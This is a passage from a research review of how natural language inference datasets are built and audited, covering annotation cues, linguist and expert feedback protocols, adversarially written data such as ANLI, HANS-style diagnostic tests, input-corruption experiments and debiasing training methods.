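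Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) defend editing in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They argue that edited words act as causes of the label, and that models that rely on them should do better on new kinds of text. To test this for NLI, they replaced words in the training data with random ones. BERT's accuracy on other datasets fell by 21 to 32 points when they replaced the words people had marked as the reason for the label, and by 2 to 6 points when they replaced the unmarked words. This is good evidence that people can pick out the words that matter. It doesn't show that a model learns more from an edited pair than from a new one, and editing did worse in that comparison.

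Transfer scores may also be weak evidence of the quality of NLI data. Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentence endings from ones GPT-2 had written, a task not designed to involve reasoning. This improved its results on several later tasks, including two from SuperGLUE, RTE and a test of word meaning. The gains were comparable to those from a commonsense reasoning dataset. As few as 2,000 examples were enough for a noticeable gain, and much of the benefit came from fewer training runs failing outright. Some simple tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not help.

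Chang and Lu did not compare NLI protocols, but the five-protocol results fit their account. Training on NLI data first made repeated runs more consistent, and 8,500 blank-box pairs gave RoBERTa a better average than 393,000 pairs from MNLI. If most of the gain from training on NLI data first comes from steadier training, removing artifacts would have little effect on it, and differences of one or two points between protocols would be weak evidence about which one produces better data for learning inference.

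## Experiments that add rules, feedback or an opposing model while people write

Pre-filled boxes and automatic pairing change what a writer starts from. Other teams left the box empty and intervened as people wrote. In some studies, linguists banned overused words between rounds. In others, experts graded writers and dropped the weaker ones, or a model tried to label each hypothesis as soon as it was written. OCNLI's limit on negators was a simple intervention of this kind. Several of the studies below ran comparable groups of writers in parallel.

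### Linguists who change the rules every week

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, gave 155 Mechanical Turk workers a short writing test, kept 121, and split them into three groups with similar ratings, of whom 37, 30 and 32 wrote for the study. Everyone did the MNLI task, writing one hypothesis per label for each sentence from *Slate* magazine. Each group produced 3,500 pairs in each of five weekly rounds. After each round, workers relabelled 500 of their group's pairs for use as test data, and the other 3,000 became training data.

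One group did only the basic task. A second group also received rules from linguists, starting in the second round. The third group received the same kind of rules and could talk to the linguists in a chatroom, where the linguists answered questions and posted examples of inventive hypotheses.

The mandatory rule was a list of banned words. After each round the linguists calculated the PMI between every word and every label, and picked five to seven new words to ban. Each ban applied to one label, so a word banned in contradictions was still allowed in entailments. When OCNLI's writers had to cut back on "no", they turned to "only". Updating the list weekly gave the linguists a chance to catch such substitutes.

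There were also 12 optional challenges. Each task showed one of them, and a writer who attempted it earned an extra 5 to 10 cents, on top of about a dollar for the three hypotheses. The linguists chose the challenges by reading the latest data. For example, most hypotheses in the first round used only what the premise stated, so the second round included a challenge to rely on background knowledge. Others asked writers to:

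- use a word that was banned for a different label
- use none of the premise's nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, or use no others
- mention two things from the premise in the opposite order
- refer to a part of something in the premise, such as the steering wheel of a bus

The first of these challenges works against a cue by putting the word under labels where it is rare. The group with rules alone attempted it 44% of the time, more often than any other challenge. The people who relabelled the pairs also checked whether each hypothesis met its challenge.

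| | No rules | Rules | Rules and chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-trained RoBERTa, round one | 84% | 82% | 86% |
| MNLI-trained RoBERTa, all five rounds | 87% | 82% | 84% |
| Agreement between labellers (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Pairs that passed the check | 93.7% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Pairs with a challenge attempted | none offered | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| Cost per pair, with linguists' time | $0.38 | $0.50 | $0.60 |

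The scores after round five cover all the checked pairs collected up to then, about 2,500 per group. The five-point gap between the groups with and without rules is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

In round one, before there were any banned words or challenges, the group that would later receive only rules already scored 82%. Excluding round one, the pooled scores are about 88% for the group without rules, 82% for the group with rules, and 83% to 84% for the chat group. So the rules group's data stayed equally hard while the data from the group without rules became easier, perhaps because its writers began to reuse the same patterns. Consistent with this, the average PMI between words and labels rose over the rounds in the group without rules and fell in the other two. But each round-one score is based on only 500 pairs, with a standard error of about 1.6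 points, so the trend within each group is uncertain.

A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses was most accurate on the data written without rules, and the gap between that group and the other two widened with each round. The model's accuracy rose in every group as the training data grew, but less where writers had rules (p = 0.049, just below the usual threshold). The difference was much clearer when the researchers started from a model already trained on MNLI (p < 0.001). Hypothesis-only accuracy stayed above chance in all three groups.

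Models trained on the three groups' pairs did about equally well on two outside datasets, MNLI and ANLI. A third, HANS, tests whether a model assumes that shared words mean entailment. Training on the rules data helped with two of its three kinds of misleading overlap, but the gain was reliable only for models that had already been trained on MNLI, and those models did worse on the third kind.

Parrish and colleagues estimated that each example cost 31% more with rules and 59% more with rules and a chatroom, valuing linguists' time at $40 an hour. Extra payments to writers added only about 4%, and the rest was linguists' time. Linguists spent 10 to 12 hours a week when there were rules, compared with one hour without them, and the chatroom took another 8 to 10 hours. The study found no measurable benefit from the chat. The 31% increase would probably be smaller in a bigger project, because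 calculating word statistics and reading samples takes about as long for 35,000 pairs as for 3,500.

The study combined the banned words, challenges and individual corrections, so its results don't show which of them mattered. More than half of the writers in the groups with rules said they would have tried more challenges for more money.

### How much of the difficulty is disagreement?

Labellers agreed on about 81% of the pairs written without rules, 76% of those written with rules and 75% of those written with rules and chat. These percentages are estimates from kappa that assume the three labels are equally common. Two people guessing at random would then agree a third of the time, so the share of pairs they agree on is 1/3 + 2/3 × kappa.

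Disagreement could explain most of the drop in the model's score, but how much depends on why people disagree. If they make isolated mistakes, those rates imply that a typical labeller gets about 10.5% of pairs wrong without rules and 13.3% with them. If instead some pairs split people evenly, the figures are 19% and 24%. A model that did badly on the same pairs as people would therefore lose between three and five points, and RoBERTa lost five.

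That is an upper estimate because the test data excludes pairs with no majority label, and models don't necessarily fail on pairs that people disagree about. Parrish and colleagues argue that noise is an unlikely cause because they scored the models only on checked pairs, and the three datasets looked equally clean to them. They think labellers disagreed more because the examples were trickier. But majority voting keeps ambiguous pairs whose labels split three to two, and the study doesn't report accuracy for new annotators, so noise remains a possible cause.

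Disagreement also isn't always a flaw in the data. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, traced some of it to real uncertainty about what a sentence means and some to annotators' biases and quirks of the task. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that researchers should identify the ambiguity behind such disagreement and label each reading separately. If rules lead people to write more pairs with uncertain meanings, the data may be more interesting, but accuracy against one gold label is then a poor measure of it.

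A more direct test would compare models only on items where everyone agrees. Parrish and colleagues did not publish such a comparison, but a related team did for a different task.

### Expert feedback in question answering

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran a randomised trial on multiple-choice question answering, not on NLI. They avoided NLI because its labels are often ambiguous, whereas a multiple-choice question only needs one option to be the most likely. Workers read a passage and wrote two questions with four possible answers each, under one of four protocols that they were assigned at random:

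- Baseline: they only wrote the questions.
- Justification: they also explained in one to three sentences how to find the answer and what made the question hard.
- Expert feedback: they took a tutorial and then wrote in three small practice rounds. After each round, three experts graded their questions for clarity, difficulty, creativity and distracting wrong answers. Workers received their scores with their best and worst questions, and only the top 80% went on.
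- Crowd feedback: the same, except that after the first practice round the best-performing workers did the grading.

Each protocol produced about 1,500 questions. For 500 questions from each protocol, ten people other than the writer chose an answer. Four of those votes plus the writer's determined the correct answer, and the other six were used to measure human performance. RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, a model trained on 15 question-answering datasets, then answered the questions without having been trained on them.

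| | Baseline | Justification | Crowd feedback | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| RoBERTa | 87.2% | 86.7% | 83.5% | 80.6% |
| People, unanimous questions | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| RoBERTa, unanimous questions | 92.1% | 93.2% | 88.9% | 85.4% |
| UnifiedQA, unanimous questions | 96.2% | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.5% |
| RoBERTa without seeing the question | 69.9% | 57.9% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
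| Cost per question | $1.75 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $3.76 |

On the whole sample, expert feedback lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 6.6 points and people's by 3.1, so disagreement over the answers could account for about half of the effect. On the questions where every vote agreed, people scored about 99% under both protocols, but RoBERTa still did 6.7 points worse with expert feedback, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. UnifiedQA did 3.7 points worse, or about two standard errors. In this task at least, expert feedback made these questions harder for models without making them harder for people.

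Written justifications did not make the questions harder. In a sample of 100, about 48 were copies or near-copies of other justifications, and most of these were empty statements such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question." Crowd feedback cost the most, and UnifiedQA answered 97.1% of its unanimously labeled questions correctly, slightly more than in the baseline. Nangia and colleagues attribute this to the graders. The experts agreed with each other fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement) of 0.65, but the promoted workers' alpha was only 0.33.

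It is unclear whether the experts taught the writers or just selected good ones, because only about 20% of the 150 people who finished the tutorial reached the final round. A protocol that graded everyone the same way but gave no feedback would separate the two effects. The difference matters when planning a dataset because selection is easier to do once, at the start.

RoBERTa was also worse at guessing the answer without the question when experts had given feedback, which suggests that this data had weaker cues. Given only the four answers, though, it scored about 35% under every protocol. As in the NLI experiments, the harder data was no better for training. Models trained on one protocol's questions did no better on the other protocols' questions than models trained on the baseline questions.

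Nangia and colleagues also asked for two questions per passage, borrowing OCNLI's idea that later items are harder. Compared with the first question, accuracy on the second was only about a point lower under the two feedback protocols, the same in the baseline, and 2.7 points higher with justifications.

### How ANLI's writers worked against a model

A writer who gets grades once a week has to guess what the graders want. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave writers an answer within seconds by having a model label each hypothesis as they submitted it. This is how they built ANLI:

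1. A worker on Mechanical Turk sees a short passage, which is the premise, and a target label. The instructions describe the labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither.
2. The worker writes a hypothesis to fit that label, and the screen shows the probability that the model gives to each label.
3. If the model chooses the target label, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. If the model chooses another label, the worker stops and explains why the model probably failed.
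4. Two other people label every hypothesis that the model got wrong. If they disagree with each other, a third person decides. If two of them settle on a different label from the writer's, theirs replaces it, and the pair can be used only for training.
5. The writer earns a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed this check.
6. The researchers train a stronger model on everything collected so far and start a new round with new passages.

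In the first of three rounds, the opponent was a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. In the other two, it was a set of RoBERTa models, with one picked at random for each turn so that writers could not learn the quirks of a single model. The first two rounds used Wikipedia passages, and the third added news, fiction, speech and how-to articles.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
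| Pairs in the training set | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Model chose another label | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| ...and people confirmed the writer's label | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per success | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Median time per success | 125 s | 189 s | 157 s |
| Opponent's accuracy on the test set | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa trained on all the data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
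| The same, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |

The opposing models became harder to fool as they improved. The writers' success rate rose slightly in the third round, probably because that round added new kinds of text. On its Wikipedia passages alone, the rate was 6.9%, below the second round's 8.1%.

The two error rates also show why the check is necessary, since in the later rounds only about half of the hypotheses that seemed to fool the model passed it. A worker who is paid for the model's mistakes can get that payment with a clever hypothesis or with one whose label is wrong, and the model's prediction doesn't reveal which it is.

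ANLI's training and test sets contain very different data. Every test pair fooled the opposing model and passed the check, but the training set also includes all the failed attempts, which nobody checked. Applying the overall success rate of 9.5% to all 169,000 pairs gives about 16,000 successes, of which 6,400 went into the test and development sets. That leaves roughly 10,000 for training, or about 6% of the training pairs, so a model trained on ANLI learns mostly from failed attempts to fool the opposing model.

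### Cues in ANLI

A classifier trained only on the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI does no better than chance on ANLI's test sets, although it does much better on SNLI and MNLI. ANLI's test data lacks the older datasets' cues, at least in the form the classifier learned, but it has some of its own. A RoBERTa model trained only on ANLI's hypotheses scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% on the three rounds, where chance is 33%. Nie and colleagues suggest that negation is still more common in contradictions.

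These scores understate the artifacts that the protocol produces. Selecting test pairs that fooled the opposing model removes cues the model had already learned, because those cues would have helped it choose the right label. The 94% of training pairs not selected this way could contain much stronger cues. Training a hypothesis-only classifier on some of those pairs and testing it on others would show how much the opposing model changed what people wrote, rather than which of their sentences reached the test set.

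In rounds two and three, RoBERTa scored barely higher with both sentences than with the hypothesis alone (48.9% against 46.3%, and 44.4% against 42.8%). The researchers conclude that the test sets are too hard for the models of the time. Another reason may be that the opposing model in those rounds was also RoBERTa, so the pairs are ones where a model of that kind gets the relation between the two sentences wrong.

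Nie and colleagues followed a recommendation like Geva's and kept some writers' examples out of the training data. They call the difference in test performance negligible, but all three models they tested scored three to five points lower on those writers' test pairs than on the whole test set.

### Is ANLI hard, or just disputed?

Some of the evidence about the quality of the pairs is reassuring. Experts who read 500 development pairs from each round flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable, and found that between 53% and 63% required outside facts or reasoning about what is plausible. In one example, the premise says that a biker hit a lamppost and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary," which is easy for a person to judge but requires knowledge that the premise doesn't supply. Agreement on the test and development pairs was also close to SNLI's, with kappas of 0.72, 0.69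 and 0.68 for the three rounds.

But those pairs had all passed the check, which removed the ones that people disagreed about most. *NOPE* (2021), a dataset about what sentences take for granted, compares checking statistics that probably include the discarded pairs. All votes agreed on 41.6% of ANLI's pairs, compared with about 58% in both SNLI and MNLI, and 13.0% of ANLI's pairs had no majority label, compared with about 2% in the other two. The comparison is rough because ANLI used fewer votes per pair, but it suggests that trying to fool a model leads people to write many more disputable pairs, and that ANLI depends on its check to keep them out.

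### The objection that the set is hard only for its opponent

Choosing pairs because one model fails on them could produce a set that mostly reflects that model's weaknesses, and other models could rank higher the less they resemble it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined this risk with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

Most of their evidence comes from filtering, because writing a new dataset against each of 18 opponents would have cost too much. Their method trains many simple classifiers on an opponent's internal representation of the data, removes the items that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats. Applied to MNLI's development set with a large DeBERTa model as the opponent, it left a set on which no model scored above 45%, although most had scored 80% to 90% before. Three problems came with the added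 difficulty:

- Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the opponent was a model of the same kind.
- The order of the other models changed with the choice of opponent.
- Stronger opponents left more items on which the original labellers had disagreed.

The last of these means that a ranking on the filtered set depends heavily on the most contested labels. Some of this instability is expected, since all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, close enough for a few items to change the order.

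Phang and colleagues trained the same models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. On round one, about half of the models were at chance and the stronger ones did better. On rounds two and three, only the largest DeBERTa models beat chance, and RoBERTa, the opponent, scored well below chance. The data was therefore hard for nearly all the models and hardest for its opponent. Phang and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because only two kinds of model had served as opponents.

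Nie and colleagues' scores show the same handicap for the opposing model. With both models trained on all the data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on round one, where BERT was the opponent, but by only about one point on rounds two and three, where RoBERTa was the opponent. RoBERTa led by five points on MNLI, but ANLI's later rounds alone would make the two models look about equally good.

ANLI's third round is also difficult for models released years later. Madaan and colleagues reported that even the largest open models of 2024 scored no more than 70% on it, though they did much better on SNLI and MNLI. In November 2026, Perez, Gabín and Parapar, in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters. With examples in the prompt, their best average F1 scores were between 50 and 67. None of these models had been an opponent, so ANLI's difficulty does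 not come only from RoBERTa's particular mistakes. But the models in the 2026 test are small compared with the best available, so their scores do not show how hard the set is for the strongest systems. It is also unclear how far above 70% a perfect reader would score, because there is no accuracy figure for new annotators.

Adversarial datasets can stop being adversarial as models improve. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes measuring how adversarial a dataset is by how much more likely people are than models to answer its questions correctly. It found that models now do better than people on BamBoogle, a set of trick questions.

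### Twenty rounds with an opponent that keeps learning

Three rounds may be too few to judge the method, because a model that learns from each round should push writers towards new kinds of hypotheses. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this feasible, they used only ten paragraphs from old books as premises and only two labels, entailed or not. Separate groups of about 100 to 120 workers wrote with no model, with a fixed model, or with a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses. Workers wrote ten in a row for the same premise, and the researchers say this helped workers learn how the model behaved and made the examples harder.

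The researchers then trained RoBERTa on each group's data and tested it on about 1,000 hypotheses that they and five colleagues had written for the same ten premises without a model. The ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then its benefit levelled off and the data written against a model overtook it. By round 20, the model trained on data from the changing opponent scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, whose implied score is about 79%. The model trained on data from the fixed opponent scored between the two. People scored 93.2%.

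| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that passed the check | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average hypothesis length, in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Not entailed | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Entailed, among hypotheses that mostly reuse the premise's words | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The cues became weaker, but by less than the hypothesis-only row suggests. The labels were more evenly balanced in the data written against a model, so always guessing the more common label would score lower on that data. The classifier beats that guess by about 17 points without a model, 13 with the fixed one and 15 with the retrained one. These gains are hard to compare with SNLI's because each paragraph has hundreds of hypotheses. A classifier can learn facts about the ten paragraphs from the training hypotheses, such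 as the name of a scientist's mother, and use them to classify new ones.

The word-overlap cue weakened more clearly. When people wrote without a model, 41.5% of all hypotheses were entailed, compared with 54.2% of those that took nearly all their words from the premise. This gap of about 13 points was only two points with the retrained model.

These results partly address the objection about fairness. Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, which had not been an opponent, on the same three datasets. It scored 83.1%, 84.6% and 85.8%, so the advantage carried over, but it was about half as large as RoBERTa's. On HANS and MNLI, accuracy was about the same for all three datasets. The gain was limited to new hypotheses about premises the model had already seen.

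A large randomised study of question answering found a similar limit after a single round of data collection. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions normally or to try to fool one of two models. Compared with training on the normal questions, training on the questions written to fool a model usually raised accuracy on other datasets collected that way but lowered it on 12 datasets from elsewhere.

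They also separated the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that fooled it. In one comparison, they trained RoBERTa on 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT, on the same number drawn at random from all the same writers' attempts, and on the same number of ordinary questions. On the original dataset that the passages came from, the three models got 41.4%, 50.6% and 51.0% of answers exactly right. Trying to fool BERT therefore barely lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, while keeping only the successful attempts lowered it by about nine points. This makes ANLI's decision to put the failed attempts in the training set look sensible.

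Wallace and colleagues estimate that an example written against a model costs about twice as much as an ordinary one because it takes longer to write and check. They think the extra cost is worthwhile once the dataset is large enough that more ordinary data brings little improvement. Their dataset reached that point after only a few rounds, but it had hundreds of hypotheses per premise. A dataset like SNLI, with three hypotheses per premise and hundreds of thousands of premises, might take much longer.

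A language model can also replace the human writer, which removes most of the cost. For NLI, *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) prompts a model to write one short hypothesis for a given premise and label, but does not tell it to avoid any known cues. GPT-4's hypotheses contained strong cues when it did nearly the same task in Proebsting and Poliak's experiment. An opposing model that had learned such cues would reject many of these hypotheses as too easy, but it could not reject those whose cues were new to it.

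## Tests of whether models use the cues

A hypothesis-only classifier has to rely on cues in the hypothesis, but a model that reads both sentences can also use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare such a model to a student whose practice questions contain giveaways. If the teacher hides part of every question, the student has to use the giveaways, but a student who sees the whole question may still learn to do the task properly.

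So an audit shows what a model could do with a dataset, and it takes other tests to find out what the model does. Researchers have mainly used three:

- They test the model on items where the cue points to the wrong label. A model that relies on the cue gets these wrong.
- They damage or replace part of the input until a reader could no longer work out the answer. A model that still answers correctly must be using something else.
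- They train the model in a way that makes the cue less useful, and see what changes.

### Items where the cue is misleading

HANS, the test set that several of the earlier studies used, targets word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI predict entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. MNLI's training set has 2,419 such pairs, and 2,158 of them (89%) are entailments. In about half of the exceptions, the hypothesis drops a negation from the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model could therefore learn a separate shortcut for negation and still rely on word overlap elsewhere.

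The researchers wrote sentence templates for three versions of the shortcut. In each of these examples the shortcut wrongly predicts entailment:

- Shared words: "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- An unbroken stretch of the premise: "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- A complete clause or phrase: "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

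A program filled the templates to make 30,000 pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest.

Four models trained on MNLI, including ESIM and BERT, were almost always right on the half of HANS where the premise entails the hypothesis. On the other half, where guessing would give 50%, they scored under 10% in most cases. BERT got every example wrong in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers were about equally accurate when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%), so their mistakes did not come from the word-overlap shortcut.

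The models' failures on HANS seem to come mostly from their training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%. Some of the improvement on HANS came from learning templates. When they left certain sentence types out of the extra data, BERT handled some of those types but scored 0% on one.

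These models are seven years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the connection to the writing task is still relevant. McCoy and colleagues guess that any dataset collected the way MNLI was will have few pairs that contradict the shortcut. That seems right, because a writer who needs a false or undecided sentence can negate the premise or add a detail, and has no reason to rearrange its words.

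HANS shows models failing on sentences that MNLI's writers would rarely produce. Srikanth and Rudinger ran a milder test that kept SNLI's own hypotheses. They took test items that a classifier had labelled correctly even though it saw only the hypothesis or ignored most of the word order, and edited the premise by hand until a different label was correct. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a lush green field, so they moved the premise to the Sahara. They made 50 edits for each change of label. The table gives the accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs.

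| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa averaged 73% on these items. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would repeat its original answer and get nearly all of them wrong, and a simple classifier based on short word sequences from both sentences scored 16%. So RoBERTa was clearly using the premise.

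The paper describes the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but this is true of only five of the six cells. Accuracy in the sixth is 42%, which is too low to be explained by sampling error, since the standard error with 50 items is seven points. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to include motives and invented details, and RoBERTa may keep treating these as signs of neutrality even after the premise confirms them.

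RoBERTa had scored 91% on the ordinary test set, so the edits lowered its accuracy by about 18 points. Reliance on cues may not explain the whole drop. A second person relabelled the edited items without seeing the intended labels, with a kappa of 0.78, or about 85% agreement. If the disputed items stayed in the set, some of RoBERTa's errors are on items that people also labelled differently.

### Replacing the premise

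Hand editing limits a test to a few hundred items. Deleting the premise is easy to automate, but a hypothesis alone is unfamiliar input to a model trained on pairs, and its answers may only reflect that. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* avoids both problems by replacing the premise with one from another random item. The two sentences are then almost certainly unrelated, so the model should predict neutral. The score is the share of entailment and contradiction predictions that change after the swap.

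Its results are less reassuring than Srikanth and Rudinger's. Across ten datasets and four tasks, how much models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. With more worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, became more accurate but less responsive to the swap. One explanation is that it learned the dataset's patterns from the examples along with the task. Adding swapped pairs to the training data or the prompt often made models more responsive to swaps.

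The test covered MNLI but not SNLI, where it would probably work less well. SNLI's writers assumed that both sentences described the same scene, so a hypothesis will often contradict a randomly chosen caption, and a model that still predicts "contradiction" may be correct.

### Removing words

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrupted both sentences of each pair in several ways, including shuffling the words and removing every word of one type, such as nouns. Without its nouns, the premise about the woman at the station becomes "A is carrying two up the of a", and the hypothesis "The woman has no luggage" becomes "The has no". A person could not tell what these sentences describe, but "no" is still a cue for contradiction.

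They tested eight large language models and several older models on MNLI and on the three rounds of ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model. To compare systems of different strength, they calculated how much of its above-chance accuracy each one kept. A version of RoBERTa trained on MNLI scored 87.8% on normal MNLI items and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept

(72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 72%.

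The table gives the same measure for four of the language models. The first figure in each cell is for MNLI, and the second is the average for ANLI.

| Change to the input | Qwen3.8-27B | OLMo 3 32B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 63% / 29% | 70% / 19% | 56% / 26% | 49% / 25% |
| Verbs removed | 74% / 60% | 79% / 49% | 71% / 64% | 64% / 58% |
| Words shuffled | 46% / 15% | 52% / 2% | 46% / 26% | 42% / 21% |
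| Only nouns and verbs kept | 34% / 17% | 38% / 8% | 31% / 25% | 37% / 23% |
| Premise removed | 27% / 15% | 39% / 30% | 26% / 37% | 29% / 33% |

When the nouns were removed, every system that answered directly kept at least one and a half times as much on MNLI (36% to 72%) as on ANLI (14% to 29%). The gap was smaller for Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but the test used only the first 400 items of each dataset.

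The last row of the table fits the pattern less well. Given only the hypothesis, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept more of their performance on ANLI than on MNLI. ANLI has some cues of its own, and many of its hypotheses are about people and places on Wikipedia, so a model may already know whether they are true.

### Cues or memory?

MNLI has been freely available for years, so a language model might answer a corrupted item correctly because it remembers the original. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this and concluded that the accuracy that remains on corrupted items comes from cues.

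One check was to search the public training text of an earlier version of OLMo for 13-word sequences from the test items. The search found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% of MNLI's. The models had therefore seen more of the text behind ANLI, the dataset on which their performance fell more. Within each dataset, performance fell no less on items whose premises appeared in the training text than on the rest. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about 4 would be expected to by chance. The search would miss paraphrased or reformatted copies.

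If models use the cues, removing words should hurt them less on items whose hypothesis gives away the label, as long as the cue words remain. This held for Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on MNLI's "easy" items than on the others when the nouns were removed. The easy items are those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right. When only nouns and verbs remained, so words such as "not" and "no" were gone, the three models lost two to four points more on the easy items. The models available to the researchers only through a provider did not show this pattern on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost more on the easy items when the nouns were removed.

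The best evidence comes from the 316 new pairs introduced in the section on audits. Their premises are Wikipedia sentences written after 1 September 2026, so no model could have memorised them. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on the pairs written without MNLI's best-known cues (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept less of their accuracy on the pairs in MNLI's style (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%). Length might explain part of this reversal, since the hypotheses without those cues are longer and so probably keep more nouns and verbs.

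Models can also stay accurate on damaged inputs for reasons unrelated to annotation. The researchers ran a similar test on BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions about biomedical research, where a classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer. Five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passages, probably because they had already learned the biology.

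### Training that discounts the cues

If a model does lean on cues, a change to its training might stop it. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, turned the usual task around. Instead of training a model to predict the label from the two sentences, they aimed to make it predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label, which no hypothesis cue can help with. Predicting whole sentences is too difficult in practice, but Bayes' rule gives an equivalent:

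log p(premise | label, hypothesis) = log p(label | premise, hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis) + constant

The first term is the ordinary training goal, and the second penalizes labels that the hypothesis gives away. The last term is constant only if the premise and hypothesis are unrelated when the label is unknown, which is a rough approximation for SNLI because people wrote each hypothesis about its premise.

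Belinkov and colleagues tested two ways to discourage a model from predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. One attaches a hypothesis-only classifier to the model and trains the model's representation of the hypothesis to make that classifier fail. The other pairs some hypotheses with random premises and trains the model not to predict the original label from them. In an artificial task where every entailed training hypothesis contained an extra letter, ordinary training gave chance accuracy (50%) on test items without the letter. Both methods reached 100% at strong enough settings.

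The gains on real data were modest. The researchers trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on 12 other test sets, choosing the best settings for each with its development data. The first method beat ordinary training on 9 of the 12, mostly by less than two points, but lowered accuracy on SNLI by an average of 1.1 points from the 84.2% that ordinary training gave.

The second method improved scores on only 5 of the 12 datasets but by much larger margins, including 31 points on SICK. These gains are less impressive than they look because the four largest, on SICK, ADD-1, SPR and FN+, all left the method within two points of the score from always choosing the most common label. The version that gained 17 points on ADD-1 fell to about 35% on SNLI, roughly the score for giving one answer every time. Neither method helped on SNLI's hard items, where a model that no longer relied on cues should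 improve. The first lost 1.8 points there and the second lost 12.4.

In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trained ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters, on SNLI, giving less weight to examples that are easy for a hypothesis-only model. Product-of-experts training usually multiplies the two models' probabilities, but this study reweights the examples instead. With this reweighting, accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the share of test items on which the model agreed with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

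Some agreement is inevitable, since both models are often right. If the hypothesis-only model scored 45.8%, as in Mathew's results table, two models with unrelated errors would agree on about 44% of items. On that reading, the new training removed most of the excess agreement. But the paper's text gives the hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7%, which cannot be true of the same model. Models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be right on at least 46.8% of items, but these two agree on only 45.0%.

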